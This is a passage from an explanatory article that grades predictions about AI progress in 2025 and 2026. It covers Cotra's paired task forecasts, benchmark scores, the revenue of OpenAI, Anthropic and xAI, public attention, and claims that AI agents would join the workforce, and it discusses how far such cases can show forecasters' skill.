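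She also predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 in August 2026 and its growth at 15 points a year. At that rate it would end the year at about 167, slightly below her forecast. This forecast was therefore roughly right, although her forecast for another measure of general progress was much too low.

Scores aside, she chose ten practical tasks in pairs. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment as of 13 August:

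| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a typical ten-year-old: yes | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: no |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a short film of festival quality: no |
| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel: probably | Make a much longer game of high quality: no |
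| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: yes | Write a paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra concludes that AI is reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. The number of successes alone doesn't establish this. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. At an even pace, that would mean about three by mid-August, and the actual number was between two and five, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. Her estimate also reflects how easily AI succeeded. In mathematics, for example, AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad and settled more than a dozen open research questions.

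AI progressed much faster than Cotra expected in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. It is still far from being able to plan a wedding, which requires weeks of reliable work with venues, caterers and guests. Even the mathematics paper on her list is an unclear case, mainly because people doubt that an agent could explain its results well enough. Cotra notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI, so her list probably makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary work.

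### Revenue and public attention

The same 2025 survey included forecasts about use. Respondents predicted the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

| Question | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
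|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Revenue was 1.9 times as high as forecast. About half of that error came from an old starting value. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was closer to $6.4 billion. The error can be split into two factors:

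30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

The first factor is the outdated starting value. The second is the gap between actual growth during 2025, 4.75-fold, and the 3.4-fold growth implied by the forecast. Even with the right starting value, respondents' forecasts would have been well below the actual figure, because hardly any company of that size grows nearly fivefold in a year.

Errors in dollars are hard to compare with errors in percentage points, but the share of 80% intervals that contained the outcome can be compared directly. For revenue, only 58% did, compared with an average of 81% for the benchmarks. Respondents were both further off and too confident about revenue. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks one reason is that they lacked good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

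Cotra came third in the survey but made the same mistake. She underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion, and somewhat overestimated most of the benchmark scores. She notes that people are usually thought to do the opposite, underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating how useful AI will be. She felt she had made those usual errors in earlier years, though she had not recorded clear predictions then.

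Revenue continued to grow quickly in 2026. Cotra forecast $110 billion in revenue for the three companies by December, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by late August. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Together these figures come to at least $67 billion, not counting any growth at Anthropic after March, so Cotra's forecast was very unlikely to be too high by a factor of two.

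Revenue is only a partial measure of how useful agents are, partly because it includes subscriptions to ordinary chatbots. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as pessimists expect. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks the survey largely supports this, though revenue may be a counterexample.

The median forecast of public attention, by contrast, was about three times too high, and some respondents expected concern about jobs and AI safety to rise sharply. The AI Futures Project likewise calls public attention the biggest error in its scenario so far. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, several of its staff did better than most respondents on the survey's question about public attention, but their forecasts were still wrong. The question may account for part of the error, because people can care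 much more about AI than they used to and still name the economy as the country's most important problem.

### Agents that would join the workforce

People who sell AI agents made the best-known forecasts about them. In January 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI's Kevin Weil said that ChatGPT would go from being smart to doing things in the world, such as filling in forms and booking hotels. Marc Benioff, who heads the software company Salesforce, spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

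A year later, Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. Agents had become good at programming, but nothing comparable existed for other kinds of work. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also said that the industry had been predicting too much and that it would be more accurate to speak of a decade of agents.

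Newport's verdict is fair for office work in general, but Altman's forecast can be defended on its wording. He said that the first agents "may" join the workforce, without saying how many or which companies' output would change. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code had annualised revenue of more than $500 million, so many programmers were giving work to an agent. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether readers take "the first agents" literally or expected a noticeable effect on most companies.

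*AI 2027* was more specific about 2025, although it came out three months after Altman's statement. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that personal assistants that order food or update a spreadsheet would struggle to find users, and that agents would be unreliable in practice, but that specialised coding agents would still begin to change programming. They later judged these predictions broadly accurate. This was a self-assessment, but Newport, who is far more sceptical of AI, describes the year in much the same way.

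Progress in programming made the broader claims about agents seem plausible, but in 2025 it carried over to other work more slowly than Altman and Weil had suggested. A forecaster could have predicted this in January 2025 by asking how easily someone can check and undo the agent's work, which is much harder with a hotel booking than with a software patch.

### How much these cases can show

The survey's five benchmarks are worth fewer than five independent tests. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, and respondents who gave a high forecast for one usually gave high forecasts for the rest. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases as

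equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r were 0.5, the five benchmarks would count as about 1.7 independent cases. The true r is unknown, and it can't be close to 1, because the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high while the one for Cybench was too low. Still, one year of good forecasts on five benchmarks says more about that year than about the respondents' skill.

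The outcomes are uncertain too, because forecasts can only be checked against scores that someone chose to publish. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasting error. OSWorld's makers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so by December the test was no longer the same one respondents had been making predictions about.

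Changing definitions also complicate questions about risk. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "High" in 2025. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April, and AI Digest announced that the question could no longer be resolved. The question was nevertheless finally resolved as "yes", and Epoch AI counts the forecast as an underestimate of risk. Under AI Digest's earlier ruling, the forecast would not have been scored at all. A question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

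The forecasts people remember are a biased sample. Daniel Kokotajlo's later scenarios attracted attention partly because an earlier one, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had held up well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped create *AI 2027*, calls the earlier scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Many other people have published scenarios that nobody has gone back to grade.

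The annual State of AI Report avoids some of this selection by grading all its predictions. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. But the grades still depend on how one reads the predictions. For example, it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the leading American ones on a major leaderboard. It scored this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 led a ranking for web development, though it acknowledged that the model did not lead overall.

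We also can't tell from a hit rate of 48% whether the forecasters were any good. That rate would be excellent if everyone else had considered the predictions very unlikely, but poor if they had seemed nearly certain. Cotra's forecasts for ten tasks are easier to judge because she gave a probability for each one. If AI manages about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by her deadline, her probabilities will have been reasonable, even though two of the ten forecasts will have been wrong.
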